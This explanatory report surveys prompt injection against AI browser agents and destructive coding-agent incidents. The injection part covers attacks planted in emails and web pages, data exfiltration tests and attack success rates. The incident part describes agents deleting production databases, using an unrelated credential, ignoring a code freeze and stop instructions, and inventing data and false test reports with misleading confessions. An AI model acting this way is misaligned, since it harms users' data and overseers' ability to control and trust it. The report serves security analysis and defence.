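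The user in this example made a narrow, harmless request and did nothing careless. The attacker needed only an email address. Atlas's agent is supposed to ask for confirmation before it sends an email, but OpenAI does not say whether the agent asked in this case. Confirmation may not be a reliable second safeguard, because it depends on the training of the same model that the email misled.

A second language model, which OpenAI had trained to attack the agent, found this exploit. OpenAI describes a cycle with four steps:

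1. **Train the attacker.** OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Here, success means that the agent carries out a harmful task, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction.
2. **Simulate the attack.** The attacker model proposes a piece of text to plant. A simulator runs the agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses this record to revise the text, and it goes through several such rounds before settling on a final version.
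3. **Retrain the agent.** OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the planted instructions and keep to the user's request, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. It gave one such version to all Atlas users in December 2025.
4. **Repair the surrounding software.** The records also show where the monitoring or the agent's standing instructions failed, so OpenAI can improve those too. It then runs the cycle again, and it can add techniques that it has seen real attackers use.

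A score of success or failure alone would teach the attacker model very little, because an attack that fails at the last of dozens of steps gets the same score as one that fails at the first. The full record of a simulated run shows where the agent began treating the instructions as suspicious. OpenAI reports that its attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker has found strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside reports had identified.

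OpenAI argues that it can stay ahead of outside attackers because it has more computing power and can read the agent's reasoning, which is hidden from users. This is plausible for the kinds of attack that its attacker model tends to find, but an outsider needs only one kind that the model has missed. OpenAI also gave no success rates from before or after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. Operator's injection monitor is another reason for caution, since it caught far fewer attacks of a new kind until OpenAI updated it.

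OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C gave a similar warning two weeks earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, told users the company was investing heavily in automated test attacks, reinforcement learning and quick repairs. David C, however, puts more weight on fixed limits outside the model, which hold even when the model is fooled. The comparison with scams understates how widely one attack could work, because an attack that works on one copy of an agent may well work on every user's copy, whereas a scammer has to persuade different people one at a time.

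OpenAI advised users to run the agent in logged-out mode when a task didn't need their accounts, and otherwise to sign in only to the sites the task required. It also advised them to check confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as asking the agent to deal with all their email as it sees fit. Avoiding broad instructions does not always prevent an attack, as the resignation letter shows.

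### What outside testers found

Researchers had begun to report such weaknesses in AI browsers before Atlas appeared. In August 2025, Brave described a prompt injection flaw in Perplexity's Comet, and according to Fortune it also warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to such attacks. Brave makes a competing browser and so had a commercial interest in Comet's flaws, but others found flaws too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents and their safety features, records several injection flaws that security researchers found in Comet that year. Some let the text of a web page act as commands, and others let attackers take data from services that the user had connected.

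Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, studied what would stop an attack once the model had been fooled. In January and February 2026, they built test websites and manually tested seven browsers on them. The table shows the results most relevant to an attack, with Atlas in agent mode.

| Browser | Reads an embedded page from another site | Types into a page when the user asks | Reads a password shown as dots | Followed instructions on the test page |
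|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Yes | Yes | Yes, when logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

To steal data from another site, an attacker needs an agent that can read that site's content and send it somewhere. The first four browsers could do both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the theft on Atlas, both from an embedded page to the page around it and from the outer page to the embedded one. They consider the second direction more worrying. Most websites now prevent other sites from embedding their pages that contain private data, but a site with private data may well embed a third-party advertisement.

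The researchers found that the other three browsers had the necessary access, but they found no injection that worked and had not looked hard for one. In the test behind the last column, the researchers' own prompt told the agent to do what the page instructed. Claude, Gemini and Comet still refused, which is a good sign about those models' training. Because of that prompt, Atlas's compliance is weaker evidence of vulnerability to injection than it looks, since an agent that follows a page when its user tells it to might still ignore a page that tries to override the user.

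OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That is a reasonable argument about how likely the attack was, but it doesn't address the researchers' main point that nothing in the browser would stop the theft if an injection succeeded. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent thoughtful replies. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research. Microsoft's Edge browser did relatively well, but mostly because its agent could do so little.

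The researchers also found a risk that doesn't require prompt injection. Several agents combined facts from different websites in their memory of past chats. If a user once visited a fake bank site, the agent might later give that site's phone number as the bank's. Even if the agent recognised the site as fraudulent during the visit, it might later lose track of where the number came from.

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the complete attacks that OpenAI had found missing. Each run began with an ordinary task on a page containing private data, such as an airline booking. The user then gave the agent a second ordinary task on an imitation of a site such as Reddit or GitHub, where the researchers had planted an instruction. They counted a run as a violation only if the agent wrote the exact data requested in the planted instruction.

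Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs (66%). Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are far higher than those developers publish. One reason may be that the planted instruction fitted the task. The agent already had to write a reply or fill in a form, so the attacker only had to change what it wrote. Atlas did worst on imitations of Google Forms, where it leaked data in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 70 of 120 on the other four sites. Forms normally consist of requests for information, so an agent has little basis for recognizing one request as an attack.

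The test has some weaknesses. Most of the pages were imitations written by a language model, and the researchers ran each combination of sites only three times in Atlas and Comet because they had to operate those browsers by hand. On the other hand, they used only handwritten attacks on these two browsers, and attacks that a language model had refined over several rounds generally succeeded more often on three open-source browsers. When the researchers removed the planted instructions, they saw no leaks between separate pages, which suggests that the instructions caused the leaks.

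Their runs also relied on private data from the earlier task still being in the agent's conversation. Starting a fresh conversation for each task removes that data, though an agent that is still logged in could fetch it again.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to agents, and Wang and colleagues built a version of this. Their program labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels over to anything the model writes from it. If the agent is about to enter data from one origin into a page from another, the program stops and asks the user. In tests on BrowserOS, an open-source browser, the program prevented every violation and slowed the agent by 2% to 6%.

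The program does not rely on detecting whether a page is malicious, so it is much harder to fool than a classifier. However, many useful tasks consist of moving data between sites, such as copying flight times from an email into a calendar. The user would have to approve each of these, which could lead to approval fatigue.

In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported more than 20 flaws in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026). CTech reports that some of the companies issued fixes, while others said their products were behaving as intended.

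### The end of Atlas

In February 2026, OpenAI made the agent more persistent at tedious work, such as going through hundreds of emails to find things the user needs to do. This made the agent more useful, but longer tasks of this kind also expose it to more text written by strangers.

OpenAI planned to announce the end of Atlas on 9 July 2026, a month before the scheduled shutdown on 9 August. It said it was moving Atlas's browsing features into ChatGPT and Codex, where it could build on what it had learned, and did not give security as a reason. OpenAI mentions security only once in its notice, where it urges users to leave Atlas because a discontinued browser may stop receiving security updates. The Indian Express reports that AI browser agents had attracted fewer users than the industry expected, partly because they need so much computing power, but it doesn't link this to OpenAI's decision.

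The security questions remain after Atlas's withdrawal. OpenAI told the press that the protections it had added to Atlas also cover the browser features of the new ChatGPT app. But one of the replacements is a Chrome extension, and any agent that works in a browser where the user is signed in raises the same problem.

### Success rates since Atlas

Anthropic has published a series of figures for its own models that give a better picture of progress than anything OpenAI released for Atlas. The first are for its browser extension Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome. Before the pilot in August 2025, Anthropic tested 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack, according to the news report *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without added safeguards. Safeguards lowered the rate to 11.2% when the agent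 acted without human approval. Willison (2025) called 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate. Anthropic did not recommend using the extension without approvals.

By November 2025, the success rate of prompt injection attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser had fallen to 1%. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* warns that 1% is still a meaningful risk. The figure may be better than it sounds, because the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, according to the software company WorkOS.

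Other tests report separate results for one attempt and for many. The security firm Gray Swan runs a test that covers agents in general, not only those in browsers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in this test succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat took figures for Opus 4.6 from that model's February 2026 system card. The table compares these results.

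| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, the same with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, coding without safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 | VentureBeat |
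| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |

The 23.6% rate from August 2025 and the 0.1% rate for Opus 4.7 aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 test consisted of attacks on a browser extension, while the later one covers agents of many kinds. The two Gray Swan results are a fairer comparison, though the tests may not be identical. In those, the rate after 100 attempts fell from 63% to 5–6%.

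A single-attempt rate can make an agent look much safer than it is. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^100). The measured rate of 5–6% is lower, but the difference may come from rounding. A rate reported as "roughly 0.1%" could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give about 5% to 14% after 100 attempts.

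The results for Opus 4.5 depart from this arithmetic much more clearly. With a single-attempt success rate of 4.7%, independent attacks would succeed about 38% of the time within ten tries and more than 99% of the time within 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. The attempts are probably not independent, because some tasks are easy to attack and others resist almost everything. Attacks on the easy tasks succeed early, so later attempts are mostly spent on the hard ones. A developer therefore has to measure the risk from a persistent attacker directly, because it can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate.

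Real attackers can often make many attempts. Sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing. An attacker can also buy a copy of the product and practise on it, so that the victim's agent encounters only the attack that worked. Many agents can also visit the same page. If 100,000 agents visited a page with a planted instruction that succeeded 0.1% of the time, it would work on about 100 of them.

An average can also hide large differences between settings. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test but often failed when it operated a graphical interface, which is closer to what a browser agent does. The coding result is therefore of little help to a company judging how safe the model is in a browser.

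Every case in these tests contains an attack, but most web pages don't, so a success rate of 1% does not mean that one in 100 ordinary tasks ends in a theft. That chance also depends on how many attackers there are and what they can gain, which nobody has measured well.

Later models resisted prompt injection even better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the attacks from the original pilot test all failed against the company's three newest models at the time, even with the extra classifiers switched off.

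The evidence does not fully support the headline about Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but the true success rate for scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 2%. The pilot test was about a year old by then, and Anthropic had since been training its models to resist planted instructions, so the result shows that known attacks no longer work but is weaker evidence about new ones. The Gray Swan figure of 2.0% after only 15 attempts shows that attacks can still succeed against Opus 5 outside the browser tests.

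### Whether people should use AI browsers

In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid AI browsers for now. On the paper's website, they only advise caution, especially with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own scripts inside any page. They argue that even a well-trained model can't provide guarantees, and that users can't make up for this because people tend to miss warnings and tire of permission prompts. Willison similarly finds it hard to imagine that releasing such agents is a good idea without protection that works every time.

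Anthropic agrees that no model will resist every attack, but it still favours releasing agents. It argues that people who refuse to use them will give up more as agents become able to do more valuable work. It therefore says developers should combine several imperfect defences, so that an attacker would have to get past all of them at once: a model that resists most attacks, classifiers that catch some of the rest, and limits on what the agent can reach. Claude in Chrome also blocks actions that don't match the user's request.

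How much this helps depends on whether the defences fail together. For Opus 4.6, the safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is discouraging. Newer models and checks may do better. But the most dependable defence, a fixed limit on the agent's access, is also the hardest to apply in a browser, because people want a browser agent largely so that it can use their accounts.

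The advice to stay away is therefore strongest for someone whose browser is signed in to a bank, a main email account and an employer's systems, where a successful attack could do harm that far outweighs the time the agent saves. The advice is much weaker for someone who gives the agent a separate browser profile with only the one or two accounts a task needs. Atlas has allowed this since December 2025, when OpenAI added profiles with separate cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. An injected instruction could still misuse the accounts in that profile, but it could not reach a bank account that the user had never signed in to there.

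Anthropic's recent results are good enough that this advice may soon be out of date for the best models. But most of the figures come from Anthropic itself, and the independent tests of complete browsers used older models. A months-long test in which outside researchers attacked a current browser with real accounts open would be much better evidence that people can safely leave an agent signed in to everything.

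## Databases deleted by coding agents at Replit and PocketOS

The best-known failures of coding agents happened during ordinary tasks for legitimate users, with no attacker involved. In July 2025 an agent on the Replit platform deleted a database of live business records. In April 2026 an agent in Cursor, a code editor, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Both users eventually got their data back, though PocketOS's customers spent a weekend without their recent bookings.

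Replit offers vibe coding, in which customers describe the software they want in plain language and an agent writes the code. Replit also hosts the code. Jason Lemkin, an investor, tried Replit in July 2025 for SaaStr, his community for founders of business-software companies. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to the technology news site The Stack.

### The Replit case day by day

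The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) recounts Lemkin's public posts in chronological order. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours and was impressed. By 17 July, which he counted as day seven, he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He had spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan.

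On 18 July Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and that it had misreported the result of a test. He then found that it had deleted his database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing without permission. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts the losses as 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the data.

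On 19 July Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune reports that he recovered the data "manually", which probably means only that he started the rollback himself. He then resumed building, and on 20 July he posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze. By his account, the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that running a test wouldn't delete a database. He concluded that the service was not ready for its intended customers, who want to create commercial software but have no technical training.

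Retellings have confused the order of events. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) says the agent invented reports and user data to hide the deletion. In The Register's chronology, the complaints about fake data come before the deletion and concern bugs. SaaStr links Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters to the code freeze, while The Register quotes them just after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created.

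The table separates what Replit confirmed from what rests on Lemkin's word or the agent's.

| Claim | Who supports it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad | Strong |
| Test data and live data shared one database | SaaStr and Replit | Strong |
| A rollback restored the data | Lemkin, who had first believed the opposite | Strong |
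| The agent ignored a clear freeze | Lemkin; Masad acknowledged the complaint but not the details | Fairly strong |
| The agent invented records and test results | Lemkin, partly with screenshots | Fairly strong, but the extent is unclear |
| The agent "panicked" when its queries came back empty | The agent | Weak |

Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and he called this unacceptable. But The Stack noted that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore can't check how he worded the freeze, or whether one of his later requests could have seemed to lift it.

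### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run unauthorised commands, had panicked and had "destroyed months of work in seconds". This is better read as a model's summary of the conversation, written in response to an accusation, than as a confession, which is how many news reports treated it.

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model has only the conversation so far to go on. That usually includes the commands the agent ran and their output, so the reply can be accurate about what happened, but it is much less reliable about why. The computation that led the model to choose a command is over by then, and most of it never appeared in the text, so the model has to infer a reason from the transcript, much as an outsider would. A different model given the same transcript could write an equally fluent confession, even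 though it had not run the commands.

The wording of the question also affects the agent's reply. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that studies have found agents to be sycophantic, or inclined to please the user. An agent is therefore likely to apologize when an angry user demands an explanation.

Lemkin's agent shows how inaccurate such a reply can be. It referred to months of work, but he had been using Replit for little more than a week. It also wrote that it had "panicked", but the deletion has more ordinary possible explanations. For example, the model may have taken the empty results to mean that nobody had set up the database, and run a command that rebuilds it from scratch. The agent generated its claim that rollback was impossible in the same way as its apology, and the claim was false. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the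 agent told him about the deletion.

Reasoning that the model wrote before running the deletion command would be better evidence than a confession written afterward, though still imperfect. The record of commands is better still for establishing what the agent did, and investigators can use a confession to decide where in that record to look.

### The shared database

Software companies normally separate development, where programmers try things out, from production, the live service that customers use. Each has its own database, and programmers' everyday tools don't have the password to the live one, so a mistake in development can destroy only test data.

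Replit gave each app a single database for both development and live use. In its announcement of the later change, quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit concedes that this made it hard to test and release updates safely. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that one database made changes simpler. If the agent added a column for phone numbers, the live app had the column immediately, whereas with two databases someone has to repeat the change on the second. That extra step could easily have gone wrong for customers who had never written code.

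As a result, only an instruction protected the live records from the agent. A company can enforce a code freeze through a setting in its version-control system, which then rejects changes until somebody lifts the freeze. Lemkin instead typed his freeze into the conversation, as an instruction the model would probably follow but might not. Repeating the warning in capitals may have made the model more likely to follow it, but the agent still had access to the database.

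SaaStr accepts part of the blame, writing that its team never imagined the two databases would be the same one. Someone who knew to ask whether they were separate would probably have needed Replit's product less.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced most of the remedies within days. Each one breaks the chain of events at a different point.

| Change | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
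|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | A command in development reaching live data | Some older apps need their owner to create the second database |
| A one-click restore of the whole project | A deletion becoming a permanent loss | The user has to know about the restore and use it |
| Agent access to Replit's documentation | Wrong advice about recovery | The agent can still answer without checking |
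| A planning mode limited to chat | A discussion turning into changes to the code | The protection ends when the user starts building again |
| A clearer display of the two databases | A user mistaking live data for test data | It helps only a user who looks |

Separating the development and production databases matters most, because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction. Replit's *Development and production* describes an arrangement in which the agent's sessions receive the address of the development database and the published app receives a different address. The same deletion would now erase test records instead of production data. Replit introduced this gradually, starting with a beta for new apps. According to Replit's *Create production database when publishing*, owners of apps on its older database system still have to choose a separate production database when they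 publish.

Some customers dislike the separation of development and production databases. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user calls it annoying during rapid development and asks how to go back. Others suggest pointing the live app at the development database, or having the agent write a script that copies development data into production. Either would bring back some of the risk that Replit had removed.

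The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollbacks that covered database changes, and Neon, a database company whose technology Replit used, had advertised the ability to return to an app's earlier code and data. Replit did not give the agent access to the company's documentation until 1 August 2025. In December, Replit described the system behind its restores in *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez. The system keeps past versions of both files and databases and lets the agent experiment on a copy.

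SaaStr says the planning mode would have let the team keep asking questions during the freeze, but that it does not truly enforce a freeze. None of the listed changes addresses the invented data and false test reports, which Lemkin had complained about before he lost any data. These may be the more serious problem for a company that relies on an agent's reports, because a missing database is easier to notice.

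Lemkin kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements", SFist reports. Jack Vanlightly, who writes about software engineering, compared the case with one he came across days later, in which Google's Gemini CLI deleted files belonging to a user named Anurag Gupta. He observed that in both cases the agent caused the damage and then failed to repair it, and he argues that developers should plan for repair from the start. At Replit, a single rollback repaired the damage, and the main obstacle to it was the agent's own advice.

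### PocketOS

The second case began on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a company founded by Jer Crane that kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. When the agent ran into a mismatch between credentials, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. It searched for an API token, a password that programs use, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

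The agent almost certainly used a Railway token. Crane says he had created the token for adding and removing web domains. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also identifies a Railway token on the user's machine, and both men reproduce the same request to Railway's API. Their agreement is strong evidence because they disagree about much else. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, instead writes that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

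Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits, so a token for managing domains could also delete databases. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones restricted to a single project or environment, but that Crane's had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. A token restricted to staging would have stopped this deletion. But the project tokens Abdelwahab describes don't limit which actions are allowed within a project or environment, so a token for managing the live service's domains might still have been able to delete its data. Railway's current guide, *Lock down production project*, warns that automated work on a live service should almost never use the broadest type of token.

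The backups seemed to be lost too, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. According to Railway documentation that Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters where staff had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

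The data could be recovered. Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of a disaster such as a data-centre fire, and Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April that the data was back, apparently in full. The outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

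Railway's main remedy was to give users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its API, as they already had for deletions made through its dashboard. API deletions had previously taken effect at once. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. The delay is a better safeguard than a confirmation step that the agent could complete by itself, because it doesn't depend on anyone making the right decision in the moment. Someone must still notice the deletion within two days, which would have been easy here, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

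Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so his claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. In this case, the agent bypassed the safer routes by using an old one that Railway had left open.

### The PocketOS agent's confession

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it replied, "I violated every principle I was given." It wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this reply as the agent's official statement. A useful part of it quotes safety rules that Crane says match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules, which suggests that the model had received those rules and that they failed to stop it.

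But the rule the agent quoted most fully in its reply forbids destructive commands in Git, the version-control system, and the agent had deleted a disk through a hosting company's API. The agent stretched the rule to cover the deletion and admitted breaking it, though a careful investigator might have concluded that the rule had a gap. Crane published none of the agent's reasoning from before the deletion, so the claim that it had guessed about staging is plausible but unproven.

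If the claim is true, the agent made an honest mistake about what the volume held and also acted overeagerly. It used a credential nobody had given it for this job to delete something nobody had asked it to delete, which resembles the search for other credentials recorded in Anthropic's internal incident log. If the volume had contained only test data, the agent would still have overstepped, but probably nobody outside PocketOS would have heard about it.

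Crane's broader conclusion, which does not depend on the confession, is that instructions to a model are advice and that enforcement belongs in the token system and the API. He does not say in his account whether he had set Cursor to run commands without asking him, which would have removed a check that might have caught the request.

### A folder that held links instead of copies

One Reddit user's account from September 2026 describes an agent causing similar damage while apparently trying to follow its instructions. The post has since been deleted, but TechRadar's *'I broke something'* preserves the details. A developer had Claude Code carry out 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data, and told it to work on copies, not the original files. Ten jobs went well. The last required the agent to clear out a test folder and rebuild it.

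The old folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to other locations on the disk, in this case the developer's live files. The cleanup followed them and deleted about 55,550 files in just over 100 seconds. Around 7,300 were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live. The cleanup also destroyed the data Git needed to restore earlier versions, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents.

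If the account is accurate, this was almost entirely an honest mistake. The developer had already given the right instruction, and a more emphatic one would not have helped because the agent treated the folder as if it held copies. A permission prompt might not have helped either, because a request to clear an old test folder looks harmless. A copy of the project on another machine, or a sandbox that made the live files read-only, would have protected the project regardless of what the agent took the folder to be.

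Better models have evidently not ended such accidents. According to TechRadar, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the agent OpenClaw on a small test inbox in February 2026, and it behaved as she intended. On her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop. In late 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reported that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus during a job that involved renumbering pages. He recovered the files through the online storage service Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

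### Careless users or unsafe products

One interpretation is that the users were at fault. The Stack suggested that Lemkin had not read the manual and doubted that his quickly built project counted as production. Commenters on Reddit told the developer who lost 48,218 files that he should have been sending copies to a remote service. Other businesses depended on Crane's company, yet the newest backup he could restore himself was three months old. These criticisms have merit, because disks fail and people delete the wrong folder, so anyone with valuable data needed a separate backup long before agents existed.

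The other interpretation is that companies sold products for uses their safeguards could not support. Replit called itself "The safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of an operations manager with no coding skills who had built software for his company. Such a customer cannot reasonably be expected to check whether two databases are actually the same one. Crane says nothing warned him how much access the token gave when he created it. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Will Madden (2026) argues that tools should remove dangerous commands, and the new version of his company's tool has no command for resetting a database. He is selling that tool, but his argument does not depend on his commercial interest.

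The second reading is more convincing for Replit, which chose the shared database, marketed the product to people who could not judge that choice, and was able to start rolling out a fix over a weekend. Responsibility for PocketOS is more evenly split, because Crane was a professional who could have kept a recent copy elsewhere, while Railway had a delay on its dashboard but not on its API. In the Reddit case, the developer is probably mostly responsible, because he gave an agent write access to his only copy.

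Deciding who was to blame also does little to show how to prevent another deletion. A safer default protects all users who keep it, including those who wouldn't read a warning. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, now covers customers who have never heard of PocketOS.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Public incidents are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because they don't reveal the total number of failures or attempts. Ten known deletions in 10,000 comparable jobs would be a rate of one in a thousand, while ten in ten million would be one in a million. Only the companies that run the agents could count the jobs, and even they may not learn of every deletion on a customer's machine.

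The number of failures is just as uncertain. Lemkin and Crane both had an audience and an unusually dramatic story that included an apology from the agent. Someone who loses a folder and restores it from a backup has little reason to post about it, and a company that loses customers' data has good reason to keep quiet. Products also change quickly, so a deletion on Replit in July 2025 is weak evidence of how likely one was after Replit separated the databases.

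Incident databases have the same gaps and can add errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* classifies the case as a harm partly because it led to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin had his data back the day after he reported it missing. The entry's text is marked as AI-generated.

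## Claude Code, from asking permission to automatic approval

In 2025 Claude Code asked for approval before edits, most commands and network access. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were programmers, who could judge whether a command was dangerous. Anthropic writes that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. In March 2026 it reported that users approved 93% of these requests and described auto mode, a classifier-based alternative that became the default on most paid plans that August.

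### What the 93% figure shows

The 93% approval rate mostly reflects how many requests are harmless, though Anthropic treats it as a sign that users had stopped paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous one approves 99.9% of them, close to the 100% approved by a user who never looks. Refusals are also hard to interpret, since a user may reject a safe command because the agent is going about the job the wrong way.

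By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission requests. Anthropic contrasts this with the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before starting work, where users reject 39%. The rejections show that users do push back, but a plan contains far more to disagree with than a request to run the tests.

A better measure of attention is the share of dangerous requests that users refuse. To measure this, Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

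Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this decline, but so could differences between testers, since those who click without reading get through more prompts. The early rate may be more informative than the decline. Five out of six testers approved a dangerous command while still fresh, so many of them may never have read the prompts carefully.

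The testers were working in a test environment, where nothing of their own was at risk. A developer whose company depends on the database would probably catch more of these commands, though nobody has measured how many more. To match the classifier, developers would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did.

### How experienced users supervise the agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They stepped in during about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

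Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting fit this fairly well. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction however the user supervises them.

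The study also compares different people. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred from the beginning to let the agent run.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to watch. The longest one in 1,000 turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' increasing trust contributed.

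The study also sampled 998,481 tool calls from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when no one was. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations. They also could not link separate calls into whole runs, so a call that seemed to lack supervision may have had a human reviewer later in the run.

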